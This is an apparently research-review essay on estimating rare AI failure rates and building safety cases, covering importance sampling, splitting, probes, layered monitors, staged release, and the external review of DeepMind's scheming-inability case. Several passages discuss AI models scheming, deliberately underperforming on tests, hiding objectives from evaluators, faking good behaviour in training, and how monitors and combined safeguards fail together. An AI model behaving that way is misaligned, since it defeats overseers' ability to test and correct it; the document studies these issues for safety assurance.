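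If a model's scores on common queries carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only common queries can do well. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecaster. In each round of training, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test part, measure the squared error, and adjust the model's weights to reduce it.

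Training can make a model more predictable by making it worse, because raising the risk scores on the test inputs also corrects a forecast that was too low. In one experiment without protection against this, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks any training signal that would raise an input's risk score.

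In the main language-model experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. An especially effective kind of prompt made up 0.32% of the inputs, so a test set of 44 had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The new training method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model only to leak less. In a second experiment, where an agent crossed a grid with traps, the new method reduced the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training's 15, but it did better after both sets of forecasts were corrected for their usual error.

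This remedy can make a model's failures on a rare kind of input predictable only if the developer has sampled that kind of input for the training data. Schwarzer and Niekum need scores from deployment-sized sets to train the model, and they tested it on new examples of the kinds of input it was trained on.

### Making failures common, then reweighting them

In importance sampling, the tester alters the system so that it fails often, then corrects the estimated failure rate for how much more likely the alteration made each failure.

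Suppose an agent leaks a password into a public file in 8 of every 10 million runs and into an email in 2 of every 10 million. Its total leak rate is one in a million. The tester makes an altered copy that leaks into a file in 40% of runs and into an email in 10%. Each leak then gets a weight, which is its probability under the original agent divided by its probability under the copy:

- For a file leak, the weight is 0.0000008 / 0.4, or 2 in a million.
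- For an email leak, the weight is 0.0000002 / 0.1, also 2 in a million.

If the copy leaks in 50 of 100 runs, the tester adds up 50 weights of 2 in a million and divides by 100. The estimate is one in a million, which is right, and it took 100 runs instead of the million or so that an ordinary tester would expect to need to see even one leak. In general, for N runs of the altered copy,

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of p(y)/q(y) over the runs y that failed

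where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of that exact run under the original and the copy. The tester doesn't need to know the leak rates beforehand, because a language model gives the probability of every token it could produce, and multiplying these along a transcript gives p(y) and q(y). This is an advantage over the factor λ for deliberate searches, which someone had to assume for failures that nobody had found.

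The copy must still produce every important kind of failure often enough to appear in the test. Suppose it leaks into an email in nearly 50% of runs but into a file in only 1 in 10,000. In 99% of tests with 100 runs, there will be no file leaks, and the estimate will be about 2 in 10 million, a fifth of the true rate. In the other 1%, a single file leak with a weight of 0.008 will make the estimate about 80 times too high. The average over many repetitions is still right, but nearly every tester who runs the test once will get an estimate that looks steady and is far too low.

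Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered copy automatically. They fix the prompt and estimate how often random variation in the model's own output leads to a chosen event:

1. Copy the model and add a small trainable change to its weights.
2. Sample a batch of outputs from the copy.
3. Adjust the change to increase a surrogate, a signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, even in outputs where the event didn't occur.
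4. In the same adjustment, penalise the copy for moving its token probabilities too far from the original's. Strengthen the penalty if a few outputs start to dominate the weights, and relax it if the weights are even.
5. After about 300 rounds, freeze the copy, draw fresh outputs and reweight them.

The surrogate doesn't have to define the event. If the event is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting data, the surrogate could be the probability that the agent issues the delete command. Issuing the command is necessary for the event but not sufficient.

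Most of the experiments used a much simpler event, the appearance of one particular token in a short passage. Yang and colleagues chose it because they could calculate its true rate precisely without waiting for the token to appear. At every position in an ordinary output, the model gives the token some probability, however small. Adding up these probabilities in each output, stopping if the token appears, and then averaging the totals over many outputs gives the rate.

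They examined ten events that occur in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small at rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Their method needed about 1,100 outputs to come within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of attempts, while ordinary sampling needed 92 million. Even including the training of the copy, the method took about 950 times less computation. The rarest events they tested had rates of around one in a billion.

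Savings were much smaller for more complicated events. When three given words all had to appear in any order, the best saving was 196-fold in outputs and 11-fold in compute. For the most common of these events, which happened about once in 150 outputs, training the copy took far more compute than sampling the original.

This method assumes that the surrogate leads the copy towards every important route to the event. Yang and colleagues warn that their penalty can't recover routes that the surrogate misses, and that evenly distributed weights in a sample don't rule out routes that the sample missed. The fixed prompt is another limitation, because an accurate rate for one ordinary prompt won't reveal failures that come mainly from unusual prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. A developer would have to contain the altered copy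 at least as carefully as the original.

### Dividing a rare event into likelier steps

Splitting methods keep the original distribution but approach the failure in stages. Suppose 1 in 10 inputs comes fairly close to a failure, 1 in 10 of those comes closer still, and so on through a fifth stage, which is the failure itself. The failure rate is then (1/10)⁵, or 1 in 100,000, but each stage is common enough to measure. With 20,000 samples per stage, the tester needs about 100,000 in total, versus about 10 million for direct sampling.

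Engineers have used this method, called subset simulation, to study structural failures for over two decades. A bridge has an obvious measure of closeness to failure, such as the load on a beam, but a conversation with a chatbot doesn't. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, learn a measure from examples that people or programs have labelled as failures or normal cases:

1. Represent each input as a list of numbers, for instance the internal activations of a model that reads it.
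2. Score each input by how close these numbers are to those of known failures.
3. Draw a sample, keep the top 10% of scores, and use the lowest score among them as a threshold.
4. Generate new samples by making small random moves from the survivors, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold.
5. Repeat until the threshold reaches the failure region, then multiply the fractions that survived each stage.

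Some high-scoring inputs won't be real failures and some real failures won't score high, so Wang, Dong and colleagues correct for both. Suppose 1 in 10,000 inputs falls in the high-scoring region, 60% of those are real failures, and the region contains 80% of all real failures. The failure rate is then 1/10,000 × 0.6 / 0.8, or 7.5 in 100,000. The 80% is the weak point, because the tester can estimate it only from labelled failures. If those omit some kind of failure that scores low, the true figure could be, say, 8%, which would make the failure rate ten times higher.

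On a standard set of handwritten digits, where direct sampling could supply the true error rate, SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of older subset simulation. The second experiment modeled a hypothetical chatbot's users as a "fleet" in which some fraction are attackers, and used the activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies unsafe conversations. When at least 1 in 1,000 users was an attacker, estimates of the rate of successful attacks differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. But the reference rates were uncertain by about 28% either way, so this comparison can't show that the estimates were accurate to anywhere near 2.6%.

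The paper also proves a guarantee that holds even if the tester stops at an unplanned stage. This guarantee mainly limits how far the estimate is likely to rise above the rate it is estimating, but a tester who wants to show that failures are rare needs a limit on how far the estimate may fall below that rate.

### Estimating from the model's internals

The Alignment Research Center has worked on using a model's internal calculations to estimate how often it produces rare outputs. In 2024, two of its researchers, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, experimented with small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They tried to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next word when the input was random.

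Researchers have tried importance sampling over inputs and extrapolating from logits, the internal scores a model gives each possible next token. Suppose that, over 10,000 random inputs, the target token's logit falls short of the winning token's by 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the shortfall follows a bell curve, the target wins only when the shortfall is at least six standard deviations below its average, which happens about once in a billion inputs. The tester gets this estimate without ever seeing the target win.

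A small error in the curve changes the estimate a lot this far out. If the standard deviation is really 2.4, the target wins about once in 3.5 million inputs, which is 290 times as often as estimated. If the target always wins on a special kind of input that makes up one in a million, the true rate is a thousand times the estimate, but 10,000 random inputs will nearly always miss that kind. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both did better than counting. Yang and colleagues note that the reference rates in this earlier work were fairly noisy because they came from few actual occurrences.

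The Center's theoretical work since then aims to derive the probability from the network's weights instead of fitting a curve to its outputs. As a toy example, suppose a network produces a harmful output only when 30 internal conditions all hold, and each holds for half of all inputs. If the conditions are independent, the failure rate can be calculated without sampling as (1/2)³⁰, or about one in a billion. But if they all hold on the same inputs, the rate is one half.

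The hard part is therefore finding all the correlations that matter. A researcher can start by assuming the conditions are independent, then revise the estimate wherever the network's structure suggests they are correlated. This could in principle reveal a failure that appears in no sample, because the structure that causes it is already in the weights, but it could still miss the failure if nobody notices the relevant correlation. The method is still a research aim for language models of practical size.

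### Proving most inputs safe and testing the rest

Proof can replace a large share of the tests. Ray and Thakkar, whose method for bounding failure rates stays valid whenever testing stops, combine sampling with automated reasoning about a program's code. Their tool, DiSE, works roughly as follows:

1. Run the program on some random inputs and record which branches of the code they follow.
2. Divide the inputs into regions according to those branches.
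3. Ask an automated solver to prove that every input in a region gives the same result. If it succeeds, that region needs no more tests.
4. Where the solver fails, either divide the region further or draw more samples inside it, whichever is expected to reduce the uncertainty more for its cost.
5. Stop when the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

A solver can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion tests without a failure. Suppose the solver proves that all inputs are safe except a remainder that makes up a fraction w of use. The overall failure rate is then w times the failure rate within the remainder. If w is 1 in 1,000, the rate within the remainder only has to be below one in a million, which takes about 3 million failure-free tests. In general, showing that the overall rate is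 below ε takes about 3w/ε failure-free tests, all drawn from the remainder, and none if w is below ε.

This has the same effect as a deliberate search with λ = 1,000, except that the proof establishes that there are no failures elsewhere, which a red team has to assume.

The billion-test comparison is a calculation, not an experiment. In their experiments, Ray and Thakkar used DiSE on a small load-monitoring program where the target event occurred at a rate of 0.67%. DiSE took about 520 runs to determine whether the rate was above or below a threshold, even when the two were extremely close. Sampling alone couldn't determine this within 200,000 runs when the gap was 0.05 percentage points or less. DiSE found the exact rate for 59 of 126 programs from a public benchmark, though sampling alone typically gave a narrower range (0.05 percentage points either way, compared with 0.3 for DiSE).

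Ray and Thakkar consider ordinary programs, and large neural networks lack nearly all the properties their approach relies on. DiSE assumes whole-number inputs that vary independently, simple arithmetic, and a precise definition of failure. It also uses the program's branches to find regions where behaviour stays the same. Even among ordinary programs, DiSE did not support 158 of the 601 in the original benchmark, for reasons such as fractional numbers, and it ran out of time on another 147.

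A language model performs billions of operations on fractional numbers, and its code has no branch that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The words in a prompt aren't independent, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. The inputs can't be checked one by one either, because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, like GPT-2's, allows around 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens.

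Proof is more promising for the ordinary code around a model. Suppose engineers prove that an agent can't send money unless the user has switched payments on, and users do this in 1 in 1,000 sessions. Three million independent tests with payments on and no wrongful payments would then give an upper bound of one in a billion on the rate of wrongful payments across all sessions. The tests would still have to resemble real sessions with payments on.

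### Lowest rates checked and unknown failure modes

| Method | Lowest rate checked against a reference | What replaces the missing failures | How an unknown failure mode could escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tail forecasting | Riskiest query in 90,000 | A straight tail, and tests that include every risky kind of query | The tests contain no queries of that kind |
| Importance sampling (Iterative Unalignment) | About 1 in a billion | A surrogate that leads to every important route | The altered copy rarely or never takes that route |
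| Splitting (SCARCE) | Attacks in a fleet where 1 in 1,000 users is an attacker | Labelled failures that resemble the others | It looks unlike the labelled failures |
| Extrapolation from logits | Rare tokens in small transformers, with noisy references | A curve that still fits far beyond the data | It comes from inputs that don't follow the curve |
| Proof plus sampling | About 5 in 10,000, in small programs | A proof covering most inputs | It lies in the unproven remainder, or outside the definition of failure |

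These rates are for very different events, so the method with the lowest rate isn't necessarily the best one for a real system. The one-in-a-billion result for importance sampling is for single words in the output of small models. The researchers knew which word to look for and had a good surrogate for it. An agent's decision to sabotage a project could take many forms, and no one could check an estimate of one in a billion against the truth. The figure for proof plus sampling is also imprecise, because the tool's margin of error in that experiment was 5 in 1,000, ten times the rate itself.

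Most of these methods are also still subject to the 1/n limit when the failure is of a kind nobody has thought of. If 1,000 random queries include none of some unusual kind, then by the rule of three, that kind could still make up as much as 0.3% of use. A tail forecast from those 1,000 queries could put the chance of failure at one in a billion for everything it covers, while the model fails on every query of the unusual kind. A proof can rule this out for the inputs it covers, provided its definition of failure includes whatever goes wrong.

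## What should a safety case require besides a clean run?

Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation to exploit it. It ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. As in other tests for dangerous capabilities, poor results by the model count as a clean run.

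In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) checked the argument from outside the company. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that requires every reason to doubt a claim (a "defeater") to be refuted or openly accepted as a remaining risk. Each reviewer first read the case alone, so that the group wouldn't form an opinion too early. The team then checked the logic step by step, worked out its own list of ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counter-arguments. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to favour their own conclusion.

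The reviewers mainly objected that DeepMind relied almost entirely on tests of behaviour. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to edit a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They found only two of the five stealth tests really informative. In one of the other three, current models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected, which the reviewers treated as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. DeepMind also gave no argument that the model hadn't deliberately underperformed.

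The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities in deployment. They decided against publishing likelihood ratios because the tests overlapped and the numbers would have been too subjective.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of trading. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the damage from CrowdStrike's update exceeds it, and one such case is enough to show that a single bad change can get past ordinary oversight.

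DeepMind clarified its main claim to the reviewers before they began, and it had a chance to comment on a draft. Its paper had anticipated several of their objections, including deliberate underperformance, overly narrow tests, and noisy comparisons with humans, but DeepMind thought the argument would still hold for the near future. The reviewers answer that it neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the case in a deployment decision or meant it as exploratory research, and they applied the stricter standard for deployment. If it was exploratory, some of the gaps matter much less.

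### What the claim has to state

The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves because DeepMind's paper didn't. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether "the model" included its tools and memory. A claim about a failure rate likewise has to specify the system, the failure and the distribution of uses.

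A developer should set the tolerance ε based on the expected number of uses. If the developer expects N uses and accepts at most a probability δ of even one failure, ε must be about δ/N. For a million uses and a 1% chance of any failure, ε is 1 in 100 million, which would take about 300 million clean tests. If the developer could accept ten failures in the million uses, ε would be 1 in 100,000 and 300,000 clean tests would be enough.

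The claim also needs a confidence level. As Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a developer can make the claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all and have little confidence in it, or have more confidence in a weaker claim, such as a limit on the probability of losses above a stated sum.

Finally, the claim should have an expiry date. According to the reviewers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's documentation relies on the assumption that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next round of tests won't reach the dangerous level either. A safety case should defend this assumption about later models as carefully as the assumption that test results carry over to deployment.

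### How to report the prior and the tests

A prior with full support doesn't fix the answer, so a developer should state the prior, the evidence for it, and the result under priors that a critic might reasonably hold. For critics who differ only moderately, this isn't very expensive. After n clean tests, the flat prior gives odds of about e^(nε) − 1 that θ is at most ε. A critic whose density varies by a factor of up to R can have odds R times lower. To bring every such critic to 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, the developer needs about

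n = ln(19R + 1) / ε

clean tests. At a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, this is about 30,000 tests when R = 1, 52,500 when R = 10 and 75,500 when R = 100. Critics with more extreme priors need evidence of another kind, and conservative Bayesian inference gives the worst case when the two sides can agree on only one statement about the prior.

For the tests themselves, Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each kind of harm and each model. The fields that matter most here are:

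| What to report | Why |
| --- | --- |
| What counts as one trial, how many were independent, and how many failed | A hundred probes in one campaign can otherwise pass for a hundred trials |
| Answers sampled per prompt, and the correlation within groups of prompts | Repeats and paraphrases inflate n |
| An exact upper bound on the raw count, and a second bound that models the clustering | The exact formula requires a whole number of independent trials, and the effective number usually isn't one |
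| How often the procedure finds a known fault, and how often it raises a false alarm | A clean result may only mean that the search was weak |
| The required strength of evidence, with the costs and prior odds behind it | A developer could otherwise set the standard after seeing the result |
| Results on reworded prompts and on new kinds of attack | The model may have learned the wording of the tests |
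| Whether the harm is probably too rare for any feasible number of tests | Further clean tests would give a false impression of progress |

In a preliminary review of nine developers' documents, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and tests for a yes-or-no harm rate. None reported how results within a group depended on each other. Kaur writes that laboratories already have all the data the template needs, but that seems too optimistic for false-alarm rates.

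The template also has a field for the strongest claim that the tests permit, which the developer reads from a table of claims and harm rates. For example, a developer that runs the 520 AdvBench prompts in a category with a 1% harm rate may claim a tenfold shift in the odds towards safety. But the developer is testing because it doesn't know the harm rate, so it should use the rate it wants to rule out and fix that rate before the tests. Kaur recommends registering the decision criteria in general in advance. I would add fields for the expected number of uses and for a prior over all rates, since the template asks only for prior odds between two hypotheses.

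### Evidence for rates far below 1/n

Suppose the highest tolerable failure rate is 1 in 10 million and a developer has run 30,000 tests without a failure. Those tests support an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000, which is 1,000 times too high. The safety case should state what other evidence or assumptions justify the lower rate.

Design can supply a factor that large, because ordinary code can confine a failure to a small share of uses or remove the means of causing it. Engineers then have to show that the code works and stays in place, since an update can break a working product, as one did to CrowdStrike's. The reviewers of DeepMind's case argue that this takes evidence about both the product and the organisation, including how the organisation controls changes, who has the authority to stop a release, and whether the model could tamper with the software that tests it.

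Evidence from a model's internals is promising but much less mature. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a study of linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, the odds that an answer is deceptive fall by a factor of 20 to 99 if a probe doesn't flag it.

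That is useful, but it doesn't make rare deception easy to find. If 100 of a million answers are deceptive, the probe will flag nearly all of them along with about 10,000 honest ones. Its detection rate also comes from tests on deception that researchers had arranged, so the doubts about planted faults apply here too.

Seth and Sankarapu therefore want developers to support a claim with a combination of three methods. Developers would use a probe, disable the components that seem responsible for the behaviour to see whether it disappears, and then check whether those components emerged during safety training. An independent verifier would repeat the work on secure hardware against thresholds fixed in advance, and would publish the result whatever it was. They think simpler versions are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set is not yet feasible for models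 above 405 billion. They concede that the three methods could give consistent results that are still wrong about how the model works.

A developer can also limit the harm each failure can do. The expected harm is Nθh, where h is the average harm per failure, so a developer who cuts h tenfold can tolerate a failure rate ten times higher and needs a tenth as many tests. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to an AI system that does research inside an AI company. One copy advises the staff but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper before the data centre is reset.

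The developer trains the system by having two AI debaters argue in front of a human judge, aiming for honest answers to win. Buhl and colleagues argue that, under several assumptions, this training limits the share of bad answers, and that continuing it after deployment keeps the share low. If one decision can lose at most ρ and the system is retrained every k decisions, then with a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a well-behaved system, grows no faster than ρk√T. Making a hundred times as many decisions raises this limit tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth.

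But if a single decision could be catastrophic, ρ is enormous and the limit gives no assurance of safety. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. In particular, they don't know how to guarantee that a model isn't avoiding some strategies in training so that training won't reinforce them.

### Two layers that each fail once in 100

Developers often combine protections, for example by training a model to refuse attacks and adding a monitor to catch the ones that succeed. If each fails on 1 attack in 100, it is tempting to conclude that both fail on 1 in 10,000. But the correct calculation is

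P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If the model and the monitor each fail on 1 attack in 100, they fail together on 1 in 10,000 only if the monitor does as well on the attacks that beat the model as on all the others. Suppose 1 attack in 200 is in a language on which both always fail, and their other failures are independent. Each can still fail on 1 attack in 100 overall, but they fail together on about 1 in 200, which is 50 times as often.

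Showing directly that the combined rate is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. Testers could instead try the monitor only on attacks that have already beaten the model, where 299 clean results would show that its failure rate is at most 1%. But if they find those attacks by random sampling, only 1 attempt in 100 will produce one, so they still need about 30,000 attempts. They can save effort by creating such attacks on purpose, provided these resemble the ones that will get through in real use.

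Anthropic's browser test gives a rough estimate of this kind. With thinking on, about 48 of 1,290 attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards. If those 48 attacks would have succeeded again, the safeguards stopped them all. Treating the 48 as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 6% on the safeguards' failure rate for such attacks. But they came from only 11 environments, and counting only 11 independent trials would raise the bound to 24%.

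Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures always coincided. To see which is closer to the truth, they compare seven ways of making AI systems safe with seven conditions that might defeat them. They find that training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model share nearly all their weaknesses. For instance, a model that learned early to fake good behaviour could defeat all three.

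Other pairs overlap less. Debate and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations directly, share only one clear weakness according to Dung and Mai: a model may carry its training over to new situations in dangerous ways. Whether developers can combine the two is an open question. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they base it on theory and published work instead of measured failure rates. Developers can use it to decide where to look for shared failures, but it doesn't supply the conditional probability in the formula. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and safety testing, which they consider promising extra layers because these methods work so differently.

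### Releasing a system in stages

A developer can use a small release to justify a larger one, a procedure sometimes called confidence bootstrapping. Suppose the developer allows a 5% chance of any failure at each stage. Under the flat prior, after n clean tests, the chance that the next N uses are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). This is at least 95% as long as N is at most (n + 1)/19. After 10,000 clean tests, the first stage can have 526 uses. If they are all clean, they count toward n and the next stage can have 554. Each later stage can be about 5% larger than the one before if all uses remain clean.

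At that pace, the developer reaches a million tests and uses after about 90 stages. The chance of passing every stage without a failure is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%, the same as if the developer had released the system to everyone at once. Releasing in stages lets the developer stop at the first failure instead of discovering a hundred of them, but it doesn't make the system any safer. It therefore works only for failures that people can tolerate once.

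The number of failures also depends on how quickly someone notices them. If 10,000 uses go by before the developer can react, a system that fails once in 10,000 uses will fail once more on average in that time. If the monitor catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after a stage with no detected failures doubles, so the developer has to measure the monitor's detection rate on known failures. The developer should also set the stopping rule before the release, when there is less pressure to explain a failure away.

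Barrett and colleagues examine a stopping rule of this kind for a new type of cyberattack made possible by AI. The developer would have one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the system offline. In the safety case, the developer must show that these steps would take no more than seven days in total. The argument has seven parts, including the reasons that connect the evidence to the claims.

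They combine confidence in the parts in two ways. One multiplies the probabilities, which is correct if the parts are independent. The other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a lower bound even if they aren't. With example figures for the seven parts, the first method gave 20% confidence in the whole argument and the second gave less than zero, which they rounded up to zero. If confidence is equal across the parts, both methods require about 99.3% in each to reach 95% overall, and the argument is only a small piece of a full safety case.

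Under both methods, dividing a vague claim into several explicit ones usually lowers the result, which penalizes careful writers. Barrett and colleagues caution that several different arguments for the same claim might work better than a single chain in which every part must hold. They still think the exercise is worthwhile because it helps developers find the doubts that matter most. A 95% result from a clean run uses up the whole 5% of permitted doubt, leaving none for the transfer assumption.

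### Can tests of behaviour support what governments ask for?

Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, checking four against the original text and relying on secondary sources for the rest. On their reading, rules such as Article 55 of the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 rely on evidence about dangers like hidden objectives and loss of control, but developers mostly supply tests and documents. The EU Act also requires human overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but sets no standard for how well they must do so. California kept the disclosure and incident reporting requirements of an earlier, vetoed bill but dropped its outside safety determination and shutdown provisions.

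Their argument resembles Santos-Grueiro's, since a model that hides an objective during tests can produce the same results as a model with no hidden objective. They apply this argument only to the most serious claims and accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower ones, such as a claim that a model's bias or a specific capability stays within a limit.

Others have more faith in tests. Kaur argues that clean benchmarks are strong evidence about common harms and that critics go too far when they call them close to worthless. Seth and Sankarapu address the view that good tests combined with a safety case give probabilities that a regulator can act on, as in aviation and medicine. They reply that engineers understand how aircraft and medical devices fail much better than anyone understands how AI models do. The aircraft industry's experience supports them, since testing alone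 never came close to establishing a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer are more sceptical still. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but giving their own opinions, they reviewed the safety frameworks of five developers from December 2023 to March 2025 and found that none stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or described a process for estimating it. They want developers to publish probabilities even when these are guesses, as they say NASA often does, and they expect that honest figures would show the risk to be unacceptable. DeepMind published a new version of its framework in September 2025 and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so some details of the criticism are out of date.

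I think the first two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different claims in mind. 3,000 independent and realistic clean tests are good evidence that an agent leaks data in at most 1 in 1,000 sessions, but they may be almost no evidence that a model has no hidden objective, unless the model fails to recognise some of them as tests.

Collman and colleagues are right that a safety case needs a stated tolerance, and the very low figures in Barrett and colleagues' example suggest why a developer might be reluctant to publish its confidence. But a confidence of 20% in a safety argument means only that the argument gives little reason to believe its conclusion, which may still be true. It doesn't mean there is an 80% chance of disaster. When the tolerance for a catastrophic harm is one in a billion, I know of no evidence today that would justify high confidence, and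 a clean run is the wrong thing for a regulator to demand.

### One claim, rewritten

For the agent that sorts customer emails, a leak is tolerable at most once in 100,000 emails. The developer reports that "no failures were found in 7,000 tests". If the test emails were a random sample, this result supports only the claim that the leak rate is at most about 43 in 100,000. The invented figures below illustrate what else the developer would need.

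Suppose ordinary code stops the agent from writing to anyone outside the company unless the email is a refund request, and refund requests make up 2% of emails. All 7,000 tests used refund requests, each from a different customer. The upper bound of 0.043% then applies to that 2%, which gives at most 0.86 leaks per 100,000 emails overall. The program that checks for leaks caught all 44 that the developer planted, so it probably catches at least 90% of leaks. Allowing for those it misses raises the bound to 0.95 per 100,000, just inside the tolerance.

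With a flat prior on the leak rate for refund requests, the tests leave about 4% doubt. The developer adds 1% for the checker, 1% for the code, and 3% for the possibility that future refund requests will be more dangerous than the old ones, for instance because attackers adapt. That leaves about 91% confidence. A critic whose prior density varies by up to a factor of ten might have only 64% confidence. About 11,700 clean tests instead of 7,000 would remove most of that difference.

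The agent will handle 300,000 emails, so even at the tolerated rate there would be three leaks on average. A rule to stop at the first one would probably shut down an acceptable system. Instead, staff will check every message the agent sends outside the company during the first 30,000 emails, about 600 messages, and withdraw the claim if they find two leaks. At the tolerated rate, the chance of this is under 4%. If the agent leaked once in 5,000 emails, it would be about 98%. The developer can now replace "no failures were found" with this:

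> We are at least 90% confident that version 4 of the agent leaks customer data at a rate of no more than 1 in 100,000 emails. The claim covers the next 300,000 emails and allows for about three leaks, each exposing one customer's record. Our evidence is 7,000 clean tests on refund requests from different customers, code that limits outside messages to refund requests, and a checker that caught all 44 planted leaks. We used a flat prior, and a critic with a less favourable prior could be as little as 64% confident. We assume that refund requests will be no more dangerous than those we tested. We will check every outside message for the first 30,000 emails, and we will withdraw the claim after two leaks or if the model, its tools or its users change.
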